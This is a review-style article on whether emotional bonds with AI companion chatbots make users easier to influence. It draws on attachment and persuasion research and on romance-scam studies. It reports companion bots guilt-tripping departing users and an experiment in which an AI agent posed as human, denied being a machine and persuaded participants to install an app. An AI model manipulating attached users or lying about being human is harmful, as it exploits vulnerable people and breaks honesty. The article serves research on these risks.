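# How emotional attachment to AI companions can be used to influence their users

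## What a bond with a chatbot is, and what counts as using it

Emotional attachment to AI is a lasting bond that a person forms with a conversational program and experiences as something like friendship or romance. Psychologists, marketing researchers and lawmakers now ask whether this bond lets the program, or whoever runs it, influence what the person believes, what they buy and who they stay close to.

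*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a Harvard Business School working paper by De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), describes an experiment in which participants chatted for fifteen minutes with a chatbot named Jessie and then sent a goodbye such as "I'm going to head off now." Jessie replied to some of them, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" The researchers took this line from their audit of popular apps, in which they sent goodbyes from simulated users and collected the replies. The only reason it gives for staying is Jessie's supposed need. It is harder than it looks to tell whether such a line works because of a bond or would work just as well on a stranger.

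### Companion apps and how they earn money

Jessie imitates a companion app, a product that offers a chatbot as a friend, partner or confidant. Replika gives each user a single companion, while Character.AI, Chai, Talkie and PolyBuzz offer a choice of many characters. Estimates of their user numbers vary widely. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) puts Replika at 2.5 million users and Character.AI at 28 million active users. Singapore Management University reports that Replika claims more than 42 million users and that Character.AI has 20 million a month. The smaller Replika figure probably counts only people who still use the app, while the larger one includes everyone who ever signed up.

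Companion apps make money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising. Of the six apps De Freitas and colleagues examined, PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai carried ads, and all but Flourish sold premium extras. Flourish is a wellness chatbot from a public benefit corporation (a company with a social purpose written into its charter). All three sources of income reward a company for keeping its users. An app funded by advertising can show more ads the longer someone uses it. A subscriber pays the same however long they use the app, so the company mainly needs them not to cancel. These apps lose many of their users over time, and some borrow techniques from games to keep them. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes companions that unlock new abilities with frequent use, and others that appear to depend on a daily visit.

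People also use general-purpose chatbots for companionship, probably more than they use companion apps. Someone may ask ChatGPT for help with a tense email and end up talking about the colleague who caused it. *AI Companions* (Linthicum, 2026) presents the findings of a workshop organised by Stanford and Anthropic, the maker of Claude. The resulting report calls companionship "a mode of use, not only a product category". *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) cites polling in which 27% of Americans use chatbots for personal matters such as relationship advice, romantic chat or social connection. That would be around 70 million adults, more than twice Character.AI's worldwide audience, although asking for advice about a boyfriend is very different from having a companion.

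### Rapport, parasocial bonds and attachment

Rapport is the sense of ease and mutual understanding within a conversation. It can arise between strangers in minutes and may not outlast the conversation. Much of the research on "bonds" with machines is unlikely to have measured anything more lasting. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human–Robot Dyads* (Khan and Blagrove, 2026) cites a review of thirty studies of attachment to robots. Sixteen of them ran for less than a day, and only five ran for two months or longer.

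A parasocial bond is one-sided. The sociologists Donald Horton and Richard Wohl introduced the idea of parasocial interaction to describe how audiences relate to media figures, who don't know that a given viewer exists. *Loneliness to consumption intention* extends the idea to companion apps but notes that the character answers immediately and personally, so the user may well perceive the tie as mutual. De Freitas makes the same point with a table that compares objects, celebrities, pets, humans and AI companions on seven features, including reciprocity, constant availability and a lack of judgement. Only AI companions get a mark for every feature. The marks are De Freitas's own judgements, and the one for sentience records whether people perceive an inner life in the thing, not whether it has one.

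Attachment asks for more. John Bowlby, the psychiatrist who founded attachment theory, described a system that works rather like a thermostat. It monitors whether a protective figure is within reach, and when danger, illness or separation pushes the person's sense of security too low, it drives them to seek that figure out. Psychologists look for four signs of it:

- The person wants to stay close to the figure.
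- Separation or loss distresses them.
- They turn to the figure for comfort when something goes wrong, which makes the figure a *safe haven*.
- The figure's dependable presence gives them the confidence to go off and do other things, which makes it a *secure base*. A toddler who explores a playground while glancing back at a parent is using one.

Mary Ainsworth, who developed attachment theory with Bowlby, distinguished attachments from other affectional bonds. An affectional bond is a lasting, emotionally important tie to one irreplaceable figure, with longing for closeness and pain at separation. It is an attachment if and only if the person also draws security and comfort from the figure and can use it as a base for exploring.

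### Whether chatbot bonds meet the definition

De Freitas argues that companions show all four signs. The evidence for the wish to stay close comes from interviews and ratings. In one study, Replika users rated themselves as closer to their companion than to anyone in their lives except a close family member. In a similar study, ChatGPT users rated the assistant below every human relationship, which suggests that the product, or the kind of person who chooses it, strongly affects how close users feel.

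The most striking evidence is for distress at separation, because companies have twice changed their chatbots in ways that worked much like experiments on their customers. In February 2023 Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play. In August 2025 OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which many users found colder than the previous model. De Freitas's team analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from before and after the two changes, and Boles reports that negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT one. Some users wrote that their chatbot was "gone". Because customers also complain when a product gets worse, the team asked Replika users to imagine losing their companion and other things, including a favourite app, a car and a pet. Users expected to be about as disappointed over the companion as over the other things, but to mourn it more than any other technology.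 The pet was the only thing they expected to mourn more. Reddit users are not typical users, and the team measured only imagined mourning, but a decline in product quality does not explain that pattern well.

Whether a chatbot serves as a safe haven is less certain. In experiments by De Freitas's group, talking to a companion temporarily reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger did. In a later trial by other researchers, daily texting with a randomly assigned peer reduced loneliness more than daily texting with a chatbot. Both results concern comfort in general, so neither shows that people go to the chatbot first when they are frightened or ill.

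De Freitas concedes that the evidence for the secure base is the most tentative of the four. Students who used a wellness chatbot for six weeks felt more connected to their university than students who didn't use one. But a 21-day trial with 183 people found that daily chatbot conversations had no overall effect on social health or human relationships compared with daily word games.

A 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* by Onour Impram of Marmara University, Attila Szabo of Széchenyi István University and their colleagues compared 12 studies of robots and chatbots with strict definitions of attachment and addiction. It concluded that the studies fall short of showing either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction (Dolan, 2026, *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*). Under the review's definition, relying on a chatbot for reassurance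 is not addiction unless the person loses control of the habit, lets it crowd out the rest of life, or continues despite real harm. The logs of the original literature search did not survive, so the team had to reconstruct its set of studies, which it does not call exhaustive. The review also does not show that attachment is absent.

Khan and Blagrove are stricter still, and object to how attachment is measured. Long hours of use, fond words and even grief can all occur in a tie that provides no security, and people show affection even for robot vacuum cleaners by naming them. Questionnaires do not settle the matter either. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* describes a 15-item AI Attachment Scale, developed in five studies with 1,259 participants. It measures emotional closeness, the use of AI in place of people, and moral regard for the AI, but not whether the AI serves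 as a secure base. Khan and Blagrove want behavioural evidence, such as whether a distressed user seeks out the chatbot and whether the same user explores more freely when it is at hand. They know of no theoretical reason why a machine could not pass such a test, but think nobody has yet run it properly.

Both sides accept the same criteria, and neither denies users' grief. They disagree about how much scattered surveys can prove, especially about whether a companion serves as a secure base, and on that the sceptics have the better case. This disagreement may not matter much for the question of influence, because a person who longs for a companion's company and dreads losing it has something to lose, whether or not the companion also makes them bolder at work. It matters more to check what each study measured, since "attachment" in a results section can mean a questionnaire score, liking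 a chatbot over fifteen minutes, or a year of daily conversation.

### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Persuasion is the broad term for any change in what someone believes or does that comes about through communication, whether by fair or unfair means. If a user mentions an exam the next morning and the companion suggests stopping for the night because sleep helps memory, that is fair persuasion, since the user can weigh the reason and reject it.

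Manipulation bypasses a person's judgement, or exploits a weakness in it, instead of supplying reasons. Jessie's "I need you" exploits an ordinary reluctance to hurt somebody. De Freitas and colleagues use a narrower test for replies to goodbyes. They count a reply as manipulative if it invokes a specific emotion such as guilt, comes after the user has clearly signalled that they are leaving, and is an attempt to override the user's wish to leave by exploiting emotional vulnerability.

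Coercion takes options away or attaches a threat to them. In another version of the Jessie experiment, the chatbot described grabbing the user by the arm and then wrote, "No, you're not going." The language was coercive, but the user wasn't actually coerced, because the button that ended the conversation still worked. An app would be coercing users if it threatened to publish their confessions unless they kept paying.

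In practice, it is hard to separate fair persuasion from manipulation. Human friends also protest when someone leaves early, and few people would call that manipulation. The objection to an app doing the same is that its display of hurt may not reflect any real feeling, and that the company profits if the display keeps the user there. Asking users whether they mind does not fully resolve this because, as Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues observe in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, the AI influences users' preferences over the course of the relationship.

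### Three claims and three possible exploiters

Arguments about AI companions often treat three separate claims as one: that AI creates bonds, that a bond makes people more likely to do what the chatbot asks or advises, and that someone exploits this. People can then easily mistake evidence for one claim for evidence for all three.

The grief of Replika users supports the claim that AI creates bonds, whatever one calls them. It doesn't show that bonds lead to compliance, because people who mourned their companion may have ignored all its advice. Jessie's plea is relevant to exploitation, because the researchers found such lines in real products. But their participants had known Jessie for only fifteen minutes, so if they stayed longer, a lasting bond cannot be the reason. The middle link, from bond to compliance, most needs direct evidence. De Freitas only predicts that raising a user's attachment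 would make a chatbot's displays of distress more effective at keeping them in the conversation. The wider evidence on harm is also limited. The *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), from a legislative commission in Virginia, found little support so far for general causal links between design features and emotional or relational harm, though correlations are accumulating.

The company is the obvious candidate to exploit a bond, because it decides how the companion behaves and what it costs, and can change or withdraw it overnight. De Freitas told Boles that attachment to an AI "is not problematic per se" and can make people more resilient; the danger is that it exposes them to emotional harm from the company's later decisions. Muldoon and Parke (2025) are harsher in *Cruel companionship*, where they accuse the industry of exploiting loneliness and turning intimacy into a commodity.

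An outsider could also use the bond. An advertiser might pay for a recommendation from a chatbot that the user trusts as a friend, or a scammer might run a chatbot that poses as a romantic partner. The company that supplied the model may be complicit, careless or unaware.

The remaining candidate is the model itself. Training that rewards long conversations can produce a chatbot that begs people to stay, even if nobody at the company asked for that. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) lists such misaligned optimisation objectives among the causes of harm. In this case, nobody intends the pressure on users. A model that pursued its own aims, and encouraged users' attachment to further them, would be a different problem, and a company's revenue figures would not reveal it.

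## Why a bond might make people easier to influence, and why it might not

Psychologists have at least six explanations for why people give way to those they are close to, most of which predate chatbots. Some require a lasting bond, while others require only a few minutes of pleasant conversation, so they lead to different predictions about companion apps. Two other theories predict that people will resist.

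### Liking and reciprocity

People grant favours more readily to someone they like, and it takes very little to make them like someone. *The Influence of Fleeting Attraction* reports an experiment by the psychologist Jerry Burger in which participants and a stranger exchanged adjectives describing themselves. Afterwards, in the corridor, the stranger asked them to read an eight-page essay and write a page of feedback. Among participants who thought they had little in common with the stranger, 43% agreed, compared with 60% in a neutral group and 77% among those who thought they and the stranger were alike.

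If influence depends only on liking, a companion that someone has known for a year should influence them no more than one they met this morning and like just as much. If influence grew over the months but liking did not, something else would have to explain it. The size of the request may also matter. *Behavioral effects of interpersonal attraction* (1971), an experiment with sixty female undergraduates, found that liking raised compliance only when the request was fairly large, perhaps because most people will do a small favour for anyone.

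Reciprocity is the urge to repay what someone has given. Kirk and colleagues suggest that users may come to feel indebted to an AI or want to please it, and cite research on human relationships in which people took advice more readily from those they felt close to. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes companion designs that foster a one-sided sense of friendship and reciprocity. If users do feel indebted, someone a chatbot has just comforted for an hour should be more willing to do something for it than someone who likes it equally but has had no such help. The effect could easily fail to appear, since users may feel that they owe software nothing, or that they have already paid for the comfort through their subscription.

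### Trust in place of argument

Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model distinguishes two routes to persuasion. On the central route, people weigh the arguments, while on the peripheral route they go by something easier to judge. *Central and Peripheral Routes*, by Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, gives the examples of an expert source and a message heard over a pleasant lunch.

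Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, tested a closely related theory on 207 students. They read an interview with a university administrator who either praised or insulted undergraduates, then gave two or six arguments for a proposal, such as sleeping much less than eight hours a night. Students who expected to discuss that proposal at a later session changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, and the administrator's likability made no difference. Students who expected to discuss something else were influenced by his likability but not by the number of arguments.

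On this evidence, a companion's charm should influence users most when they see little at stake, such as in choosing headphones, and least when they see a lot at stake, such as in deciding whether to leave a husband. This is compatible with the 1971 result, because Chaiken measured opinions while the earlier experiment measured favours, and people can do a friend a large favour without changing their beliefs.

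An emotional bond may make people easier to influence if it leads them to trust the companion. Priester and Petty (1995), in *Source Attributions and Persuasion*, proposed that people who prefer to save mental effort stop scrutinising a message when they can assume the speaker is truthful. A researcher could test this by having a companion give some users good reasons for a suggestion and others poor ones. If the proposal holds, the quality of the reasons should matter less as users come to trust the companion. But a friendly manner may not produce that trust. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, found that people who trusted an AI assistant more were also more likely to be persuaded by it, but found no sign that a warm tone made it more persuasive by raising trust.

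### What users reveal about themselves

An emotional bond can make users easier to influence by encouraging them to confide in their companion. Someone who learns that a user dreads disappointing their father, for example, knows which appeal to try. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* notes that companion apps usually remember more personal details than other assistants do, including birthdays and the names of relatives. Anyone who obtained the chat history could use it to influence the user, even if the user felt no loyalty at that point.

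Evidence on whether tailored messages are more persuasive is mixed. In a series of political experiments by Yazan and colleagues, personalisation at first looked like the most effective strategy. Only the fourth experiment included a group that received untailored replies, and it found no significant difference between tailored and untailored replies. A study with 77,000 participants also found no benefit, although in another study a personalised GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans. Much of this work tailored messages to demographics or stated opinions, which are much cruder than what people tell a companion. To test directly whether disclosure gives a companion influence, researchers could erase its memory without changing its manner. If it does, users should then follow its suggestions less often.

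### Dependence, commitment and isolation

The sociologist Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, argued that power belongs to a relationship, not to a person. He wrote this as P(ab) = D(ba), meaning that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. B's dependence grows with how much B wants what A provides and shrinks with how easily B could get it elsewhere. Emerson measured A's power by how much resistance from B it could overcome. He pointed out that someone who relies on another person for love and respect might follow that person into crime.

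The theory explains why fear of losing the bond could make users of companion apps comply with a company's demands. A company with millions of subscribers barely depends on any one of them, while a user may have nobody else to talk to. The user can reduce the company's advantage by caring less about companionship or by finding it elsewhere. Emerson also described a less healthy adjustment, which he called cost reduction, in which the weaker party changes their own values so that a demand hurts less. For example, a user who felt uneasy about buying a companion virtual gifts might decide that this is what couples do. The user would then feel better about that demand but would be just as exposed to the next one.

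Emerson's theory predicts that users will comply less with a companion's requests when they gain a good alternative, such as a new friend or a rival app that can import their old conversations, even if they remain as fond of the companion as before. The theory also implies that a peaceful relationship isn't evidence that the companion lacks power, because power shows only when the stronger party asks for something the other doesn't want to give.

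Some users seem to fear for the companion more than for themselves. Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user who realised that the companion's existence depended on their conversations and wondered how it could go on without the user. The researchers hypothesise that people may become unable to give up this sense of responsibility, and may spend time and money on it. If so, switching to another companion would not free them, because the old one would still seem to need them.

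Commitment can make people who have done a small favour more likely to agree to a larger one. *Compliance*, a Macmillan textbook chapter, describes an experiment in which 51% of participants who had first signed a petition about homelessness agreed to spend a Saturday afternoon sorting food donations, compared with 32% of those who had not. The chapter's explanation is that signing changed how the signers saw themselves. A user who has spent months reassuring a companion, remembering its "birthday" and paying for its upgrades might likewise come to see themselves as someone who looks after it. If so, among equally attached users, those who had done small favours should be more likely to do larger ones. But the petition worked without any bond, so such a result would show that a companion has many chances to use this technique, not that affection makes it work.

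The last mechanism is isolation from other people. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* (Fransen, Smit and Verlegh, 2015), a review, describes how people defend an opinion by thinking of others who share it. Someone who talks mainly to a companion has fewer such people to think of and fewer who might object, which is one reason abusers isolate their partners. Users with few confidants should therefore comply more than equally attached users with many. Loneliness complicates this comparison, because lonely people may be drawn to companions and also be easier to influence for other reasons. A more informative test would have some users discuss each suggestion with a friend before acting, to see whether the companion's influence disappears.

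### Reasons to expect resistance

Reactance is the anger and resistance people feel when they sense that their freedom is under pressure. *When Visual Communication Backfires* presents the theory as a causal chain that begins with people's belief that they can choose freely. A persuasive message can threaten that freedom, and reactance is the drive to restore it. Fransen and colleagues describe it as a mixture of anger and counter-argument, and note that it can arise even when the advice is in the person's interest. It can also produce a boomerang effect, in which people do the opposite of what the message urged. (De Freitas and colleagues measured anger, as well as curiosity, in their experiments with goodbyes.)

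The theory alone doesn't show whether a bond weakens or strengthens reactance. A request from a friend may feel less like an order, and *Polite But Boring?* (2026), a study of chatbot feedback, cites an earlier experiment in which social cues reduced people's reactance to a robot's controlling language. But a possessive partner threatens more of a person's freedom than a pushy shop assistant does. To find out, researchers could have a companion hint at something to some users and demand it from others. If reactance is strong, the demand should work less well than the hint. A smaller gap among more attached users would suggest that a bond weakens reactance, and a larger one would suggest that it strengthens it.

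People may also be put off by a show of closeness before the chatbot has asked for anything. In the US study in *CompanionSim* (2026), participants rated chatbots that displayed companionship behaviours as slightly less likable than others, and trusted their competence less. Women accounted for much of this difference, and there was no significant effect among men. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) found that people preferred a model that sought a social bond moderately to one that sought it intensely. Neither result shows how someone responds to a companion they chose and kept, but both make it doubtful that more affection always means more influence.

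*The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) describes how people learn the motives and tactics of advertisers and salespeople over their lives, and use this knowledge to cope with attempts to persuade them. For example, recognising that a puppy in an advertisement is a tactic changes how someone sees it. *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (Isaac and Calder, 2025) describes how widely researchers in marketing and other fields have taken up the idea. The model predicts that users will discount a companion's recommendation if they learn that it earns the company money.

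Whether users discount a companion's recommendations depends largely on whom they suspect. Someone who sees the companion and the company as one seller should discount everything the companion recommends. But someone who sees the companion as a friend that runs on a greedy company's servers could deeply distrust the company and still take the companion's advice. An experiment on disclosure should therefore ask participants whose idea they think the recommendation was.

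Closeness may also hurt the seller more if users discover its motive, because people expect a confidant to be on their side and don't expect that of an advertisement. Knox and colleagues raise the possibility that users may feel betrayed in a different case, when they learn that their companion carries on many other relationships at once. If the same holds for hidden motives, attached users should comply more than others before they discover the motive and less afterwards. This would give a company that hopes to keep a subscriber for years a reason to be careful, but it would not deter a scammer who needs only a single payment.

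### More suggestions, or more agreement

These theories mostly concern whether someone accepts a given request, but a bond could also add influence by giving the companion more opportunities to persuade. Persuasion research has long distinguished between receiving a message and accepting it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) applies this distinction to voters, who must receive a political message before they can accept it. In its experiments, chatbots persuaded the people who talked to them about as well as campaign advertisements did. The harder problem was getting large numbers of voters to talk to a political chatbot. A companion app doesn't have that problem, because its users open it themselves, often every day.

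An invented example separates the two routes. Suppose a companion makes one suggestion a week, and the user has a 5% chance (*p*) of following each one. If following one suggestion doesn't affect the chance of following the next, the chance that the user follows at least one of *n* suggestions is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Over ten weeks, this is 40%. The other rows change the number of suggestions, the user's readiness to follow them, or both.

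| Suggestions a week | Chance of following each | Chance of following at least one in ten weeks | Average number followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 40% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 5% | 79% | 1.5 |
| 1 | 7% | 52% | 0.7 |
| 3 | 7% | 89% | 2.1 |

With these numbers, tripling the suggestions has a far larger effect than making the user more willing to agree. The user in the second row is no more compliant than the one in the first, but spends more time with the companion.

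The 79% figure treats each suggestion as independent, which likely makes it too high. If half of all users never follow a suggestion and the other half follow 10% of them, the average is still 5%, but only 48% of users follow at least one when given three suggestions a week for ten weeks. Repetition might also lower the probability of following a suggestion over that time by provoking reactance, or raise it by building commitment.

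An experiment in which a chatbot makes a single request can't detect the exposure route, because everyone receives the same number of requests. It could detect the rise from 5% to 7%, but would need roughly 2,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of doing so. Kirk and colleagues similarly note that research on political persuasion typically examines single exchanges, so it may underestimate how much an AI can influence someone within a long relationship.

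### A test of the theory

Comparing attached users with unattached ones would not show whether the bond makes people easier to influence, since people who become attached may already have been lonelier or more trusting. Researchers cannot assign attachment itself at random, but they can randomise what encourages it. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) did this by assigning only some of its participants to Replika. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, 2,028 British adults talked to versions of the same model every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to vary how much it encouraged a relationship. This comparison is cleaner because the groups otherwise used the same system.

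The test would have to run for about three weeks, because in *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), people who already had AI companions did not begin to respond to a generic chatbot as they did to their own companions until the third week.

The AI should then ask for something that benefits someone else. If a companion recommends more sleep and the user goes to bed, the user may have recognised good advice. Researchers can separate compliance from good judgement by having the AI ask the user to choose a slightly worse product that pays the seller a commission, or to give part of the study payment to a stranger's cause. The results of the four-week trial include no request of this kind. The stakes should be small, and the researchers should explain the purpose afterwards and return any money.

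Half the participants should receive the request from their own companion and half from an unfamiliar chatbot with the same manner and the same information about them. This would separate the effect of the bond from the effects of friendliness and of using what participants had disclosed. Within each half, some participants should learn beforehand who benefits, to test the effect of persuasion knowledge. In the first phase, the researchers should fix the number of requests so they can measure how often participants accept. In the second, they should let participants talk as often as they like and measure how many requests they receive. If participants in the first phase refuse their own companion as often as others refuse the unfamiliar chatbot, the bond has not made them more compliant, even if they say they will miss their companion.

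## Romance scams, and a week-long test of an AI in the scammer's role

Romance scams are among the best-documented cases of someone building a bond in order to ask for money. No ethics board would let researchers make people fall in love and then take their savings, but criminals do this every day. Until recently, the scammer was always a person. A group of researchers has now tested an AI in that role for a week.

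### How the scam works

A newer kind of romance scam ends in a fake investment. It first appeared in China in early 2016, according to *Victim as a Service* (2025). Many people call it "pig butchering", because the scammer fattens the victim before the slaughter. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, object to that name as dehumanising and call it romance-baiting. They interviewed five victims and 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers whom traffickers had forced into the work, and the other 30 included managers, money launderers and AI specialists.

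Workers begin by messaging large numbers of strangers, through dating profiles or texts that seem to have reached the wrong number. A scammers' playbook excerpted in *Love as Bait* lists greetings under the heading "Ways of saying hi to a client". Within a few conversations the worker learns the target's job, family, daily schedule and investing experience. The team drops people who have little money, reply rarely or keep raising doubts, and pursues those who seem lonely and eager for company. At this stage the workers are looking for people likely to form a bond. It is therefore hard to generalise from victims to everyone else, because scammers picked them for being easy to influence.

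The second stage takes weeks or months. The worker messages every day, claims to share the target's interests and values, and gradually reveals an invented life story that includes successful investments. The worker moves the conversation to a private messaging app and may persuade the target to delete their dating apps, a mild version of the isolation that abusive partners impose.

In the third stage, a senior scammer steers the target to a fake investment site. The site shows invented profits and often pays out a small withdrawal, after which the scammer presses for larger deposits. Targets who try to withdraw their money face fees and "system errors" until they give up or have nothing left. Targets go to the site because of their bond with the scammer, but the false profits and the real first payout also help persuade them to deposit more.

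One victim told the researchers about refusing for a long time to invest. The scammer praised this caution, apologised for causing any discomfort and suggested that the victim help manage the scammer's own account instead. He then began talking about moving to the same city and building a life together, and the victim gradually gave in.

Of the 145 insiders, 127 described a systematic handover between stages. A worker would spend weeks winning someone's affection and then pass the account to a manager, who carried on as the same character. The victim is therefore attached to the character, and whoever controls the character can use that attachment.

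### What victims say about the bond

For *The Scammers Persuasive Techniques Model*, Whitty (2013) interviewed 20 victims of an older kind of romance scam, in which the scammer usually invents an emergency. Sixteen had lost between £300 and £240,000, and the other four had lost no money but still felt like victims. All 20 had hoped to find an ideal partner, come across a profile that seemed to offer one, and gone through a period of grooming in which the scammer won their trust. Whitty concluded that the grooming determined who went on to pay. After the first payment, the scammer invented further crises or made a string of smaller requests, and some victims were sexually exploited or scammed a second time.

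Daily routine was a large part of the grooming. Judy, one of the victims, received an email every morning and chatted for about two hours every night. She described feeling "completely addicted", worrying whenever there was a gap between messages and relaxing as soon as one arrived. That resembles the separation distress that psychologists treat as a sign of attachment, although she was describing it from memory.

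The most suggestive case is a man who ended one relationship after two weeks, when the scammer claimed to be on a business trip to Nigeria and asked for money. When he was interviewed, he was still talking to a second scammer, who claimed to live in Romania. He believed that relationship was real because this scammer had waited more than a year before asking for anything. Whitty takes the case as a sign that people don't always refuse to pay because they know about the scam, and that more skilful grooming makes a victim more likely to be taken in. But the two scammers presumably differed in skill as well as patience, so the case can't show how much the extra time mattered.

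Dependence fits these accounts better than the other mechanisms that might link a bond to compliance. Scammers often threatened to end the relationship if the victim didn't pay, and one woman, Pam, sent money after a break-up and reconciliation by email. Reciprocity seems to have mattered less. Only a couple of scammers sent gifts before asking for money. When Ann received flowers, chocolates and a teddy bear, a sceptical friend took them as proof that the man was genuine, so the gifts may have worked more as evidence than as a favour to repay.

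The interviews also suggest that victims kept thinking about what they were told. Many asked for proof, and the scammers sent boarding passes and official-looking letters. One woman wondered why an American general would fly with a Nigerian airline, but accepted the explanation that a Nigerian ambassador was involved in his work. Whitty therefore doubts that the scam is well explained by the elaboration likelihood model, in which people can be persuaded without weighing the arguments closely. She prefers cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs, which people can relieve by explaining one of them away. On this account, victims still looked for evidence, but the bond made them more willing to accept a weak answer.

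Victims can also stay attached after they learn of the fraud. When police told victims about it, most of them went back to the same scammer or fell for a new one. Some scammers confessed, said they had since fallen in love for real, and later asked for more money. *Romance Scams*, an article on brain stimulation and romantic imagery, cites a qualitative study in which most victims found losing the relationship more upsetting than losing the money.

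Whitty recruited her small sample through a British police agency and from volunteers in an earlier survey, so it largely leaves out people who refused the scammer early and forgot about it. Larger collections suggest that her victims weren't unusual. Acharya and Holz (2024), in *An Explorative Study of Pig Butchering Scams*, analysed 2,570 victims' accounts and found that 1,427 described how the scammer built a relationship and 1,280 described emotional manipulation. Lazarus, Whittaker and colleagues, in *What do we know about online romance fraud studies?*, say that Whitty's model has become the field's dominant framework, but that it has limitations and that every study of victims they found, apart from those in Malaysia, used data from the Global North.

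A harder problem is that nobody can separate the effect of the bond from the effect of the lies. If Pam's partner had been real and in trouble, sending him money would have been a normal thing to do. Her payment shows that she believed him and cared about him, but it doesn't show that caring made her ignore her judgement.

### How much people lose

Americans reported losing $929 million to romance and other confidence scams in 2025, up from $672 million the year before, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Losses averaged about $40,000 per complaint, and people aged 60 and over accounted for $584 million of the total. The total probably leaves out much romance-baiting, because the FBI counts cryptocurrency investment fraud separately, at $7.2 billion. Some victims of that fraud met the scammer on a dating app and others clicked on an advertisement, but the figures don't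 show how many had formed a bond with the scammer.

The Federal Trade Commission, or FTC (2026), gives a higher figure for romance scams, $1.48 billion. The agency wrote "million" in its notice, but this must be a mistake, because losses in its own data had already passed $1.16 billion by the end of September, according to Global Dating Insights' *Romance Scams Outpace Other Fraud Types at $1.16 Billion*. The FTC also gives a loss of $2,020 per person, which is almost certainly a median. An average of $2,020 would imply more than 700,000 victims, and the agency received only 55,604 complaints in the first nine months of the year. So the typical victim who reports a loss seems to lose about $2,000, while a minority lose their life savings.

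The two agencies' totals shouldn't be added together, because some victims complain to both. Both totals are also probably far too low. The FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026) cites a study in which only 4.8% of people who experienced mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau.

The FBI attributes only about 2% of the 2025 romance and confidence losses, or $19 million, to scams that probably involved AI, and this includes calls in which a cloned voice imitates a relative in distress. But victims can't easily tell whether a chatbot wrote the messages they received. In the 34 interviews that Gressel and colleagues conducted from late 2024 onwards, every insider said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mainly to translate messages, polish their tone or draft replies.

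None of the insiders described an AI that ran the whole trust-building stage by itself. They said cost was the main obstacle, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than a commercial model. Even so, the potential for automation is large. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on making contact and building trust, almost entirely by text and from scripts. The researchers apply this percentage to scam labour in general, but other divisions may be organised differently.

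### The seven-day experiment

To test whether an AI could do the trust-building, the researchers recruited volunteers from a university community and its networks for what they described as a study of online relationships. Of the 32 people who enrolled, 10 withdrew, leaving 22 aged 18 to over 65. Each chatted with two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each partner. One partner was a member of university staff, and the other was an AI agent that ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and partly on GPT-4o. Participants believed both were human, and the AI denied being a machine when they asked.

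Both partners kept the conversation platonic and followed a seven-day plan the researchers drew from scammers' playbooks and victims' chats. The AI began with small talk and moved on to more personal subjects. On the fourth day it claimed to be ill to win sympathy, and on the fifth it mentioned helping a friend improve an app. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

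Participants then rated both partners on several scales of trust and connection. The AI scored higher overall (p = 0.007). If people trusted the two partners equally, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about seven times in a thousand. The difference was clearest for emotional trust, which includes feeling able to confide in the partner (p = 0.004). It was less clear for reliability, which includes confidence that the partner would keep a promise (p = 0.076), and for trust in online communication (p = 0.085).

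When asked to install an app, 46% of participants did so for the AI partner and 18% for the human partner. One participant called the AI "almost addictive", and another wrote, after learning that one partner was an AI, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real."

### What the experiment can and cannot support

The installation rates correspond to about ten people for the AI's request and four for the other. Gressel and colleagues call the AI's rate significantly higher, but they don't report a statistical test of the difference. Every participant received both requests, so only those who installed one app and not the other provide evidence of a difference. Whether the difference is significant therefore depends on how many people installed both apps, which the researchers don't report either.

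| People who installed both apps | Only the AI's app | Only the human's app | Chance of a split this uneven if the partners were equally persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 3% |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 7% |
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 18% |

The difference is statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if everyone who installed the human's app also installed the AI's. The evidence for the finding about trust is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence for the finding about compliance.

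The requests also differed. The human recommended a puzzle app, while the AI recommended a productivity app that it claimed to have helped improve. Some participants may simply have found a productivity app more useful, or have wanted to help a friend with a project. The researchers could have ruled this out by swapping the AI's and the human's apps for half the participants.

The human partners were probably less effective than real scammers. They had six hours of training and chatted as part of their ordinary jobs, while workers in the compounds have months of practice and face violence if they miss their quotas. The researchers call the humans' performance a conservative estimate of what a syndicate could achieve. The AI also replied within minutes and restarted the conversation after long silences. Participants sent it 70% to 80% of all their messages, which gave it far more opportunity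 to win them over. Its advantage may have come from always being available, and a human with nothing else to do might have matched it.

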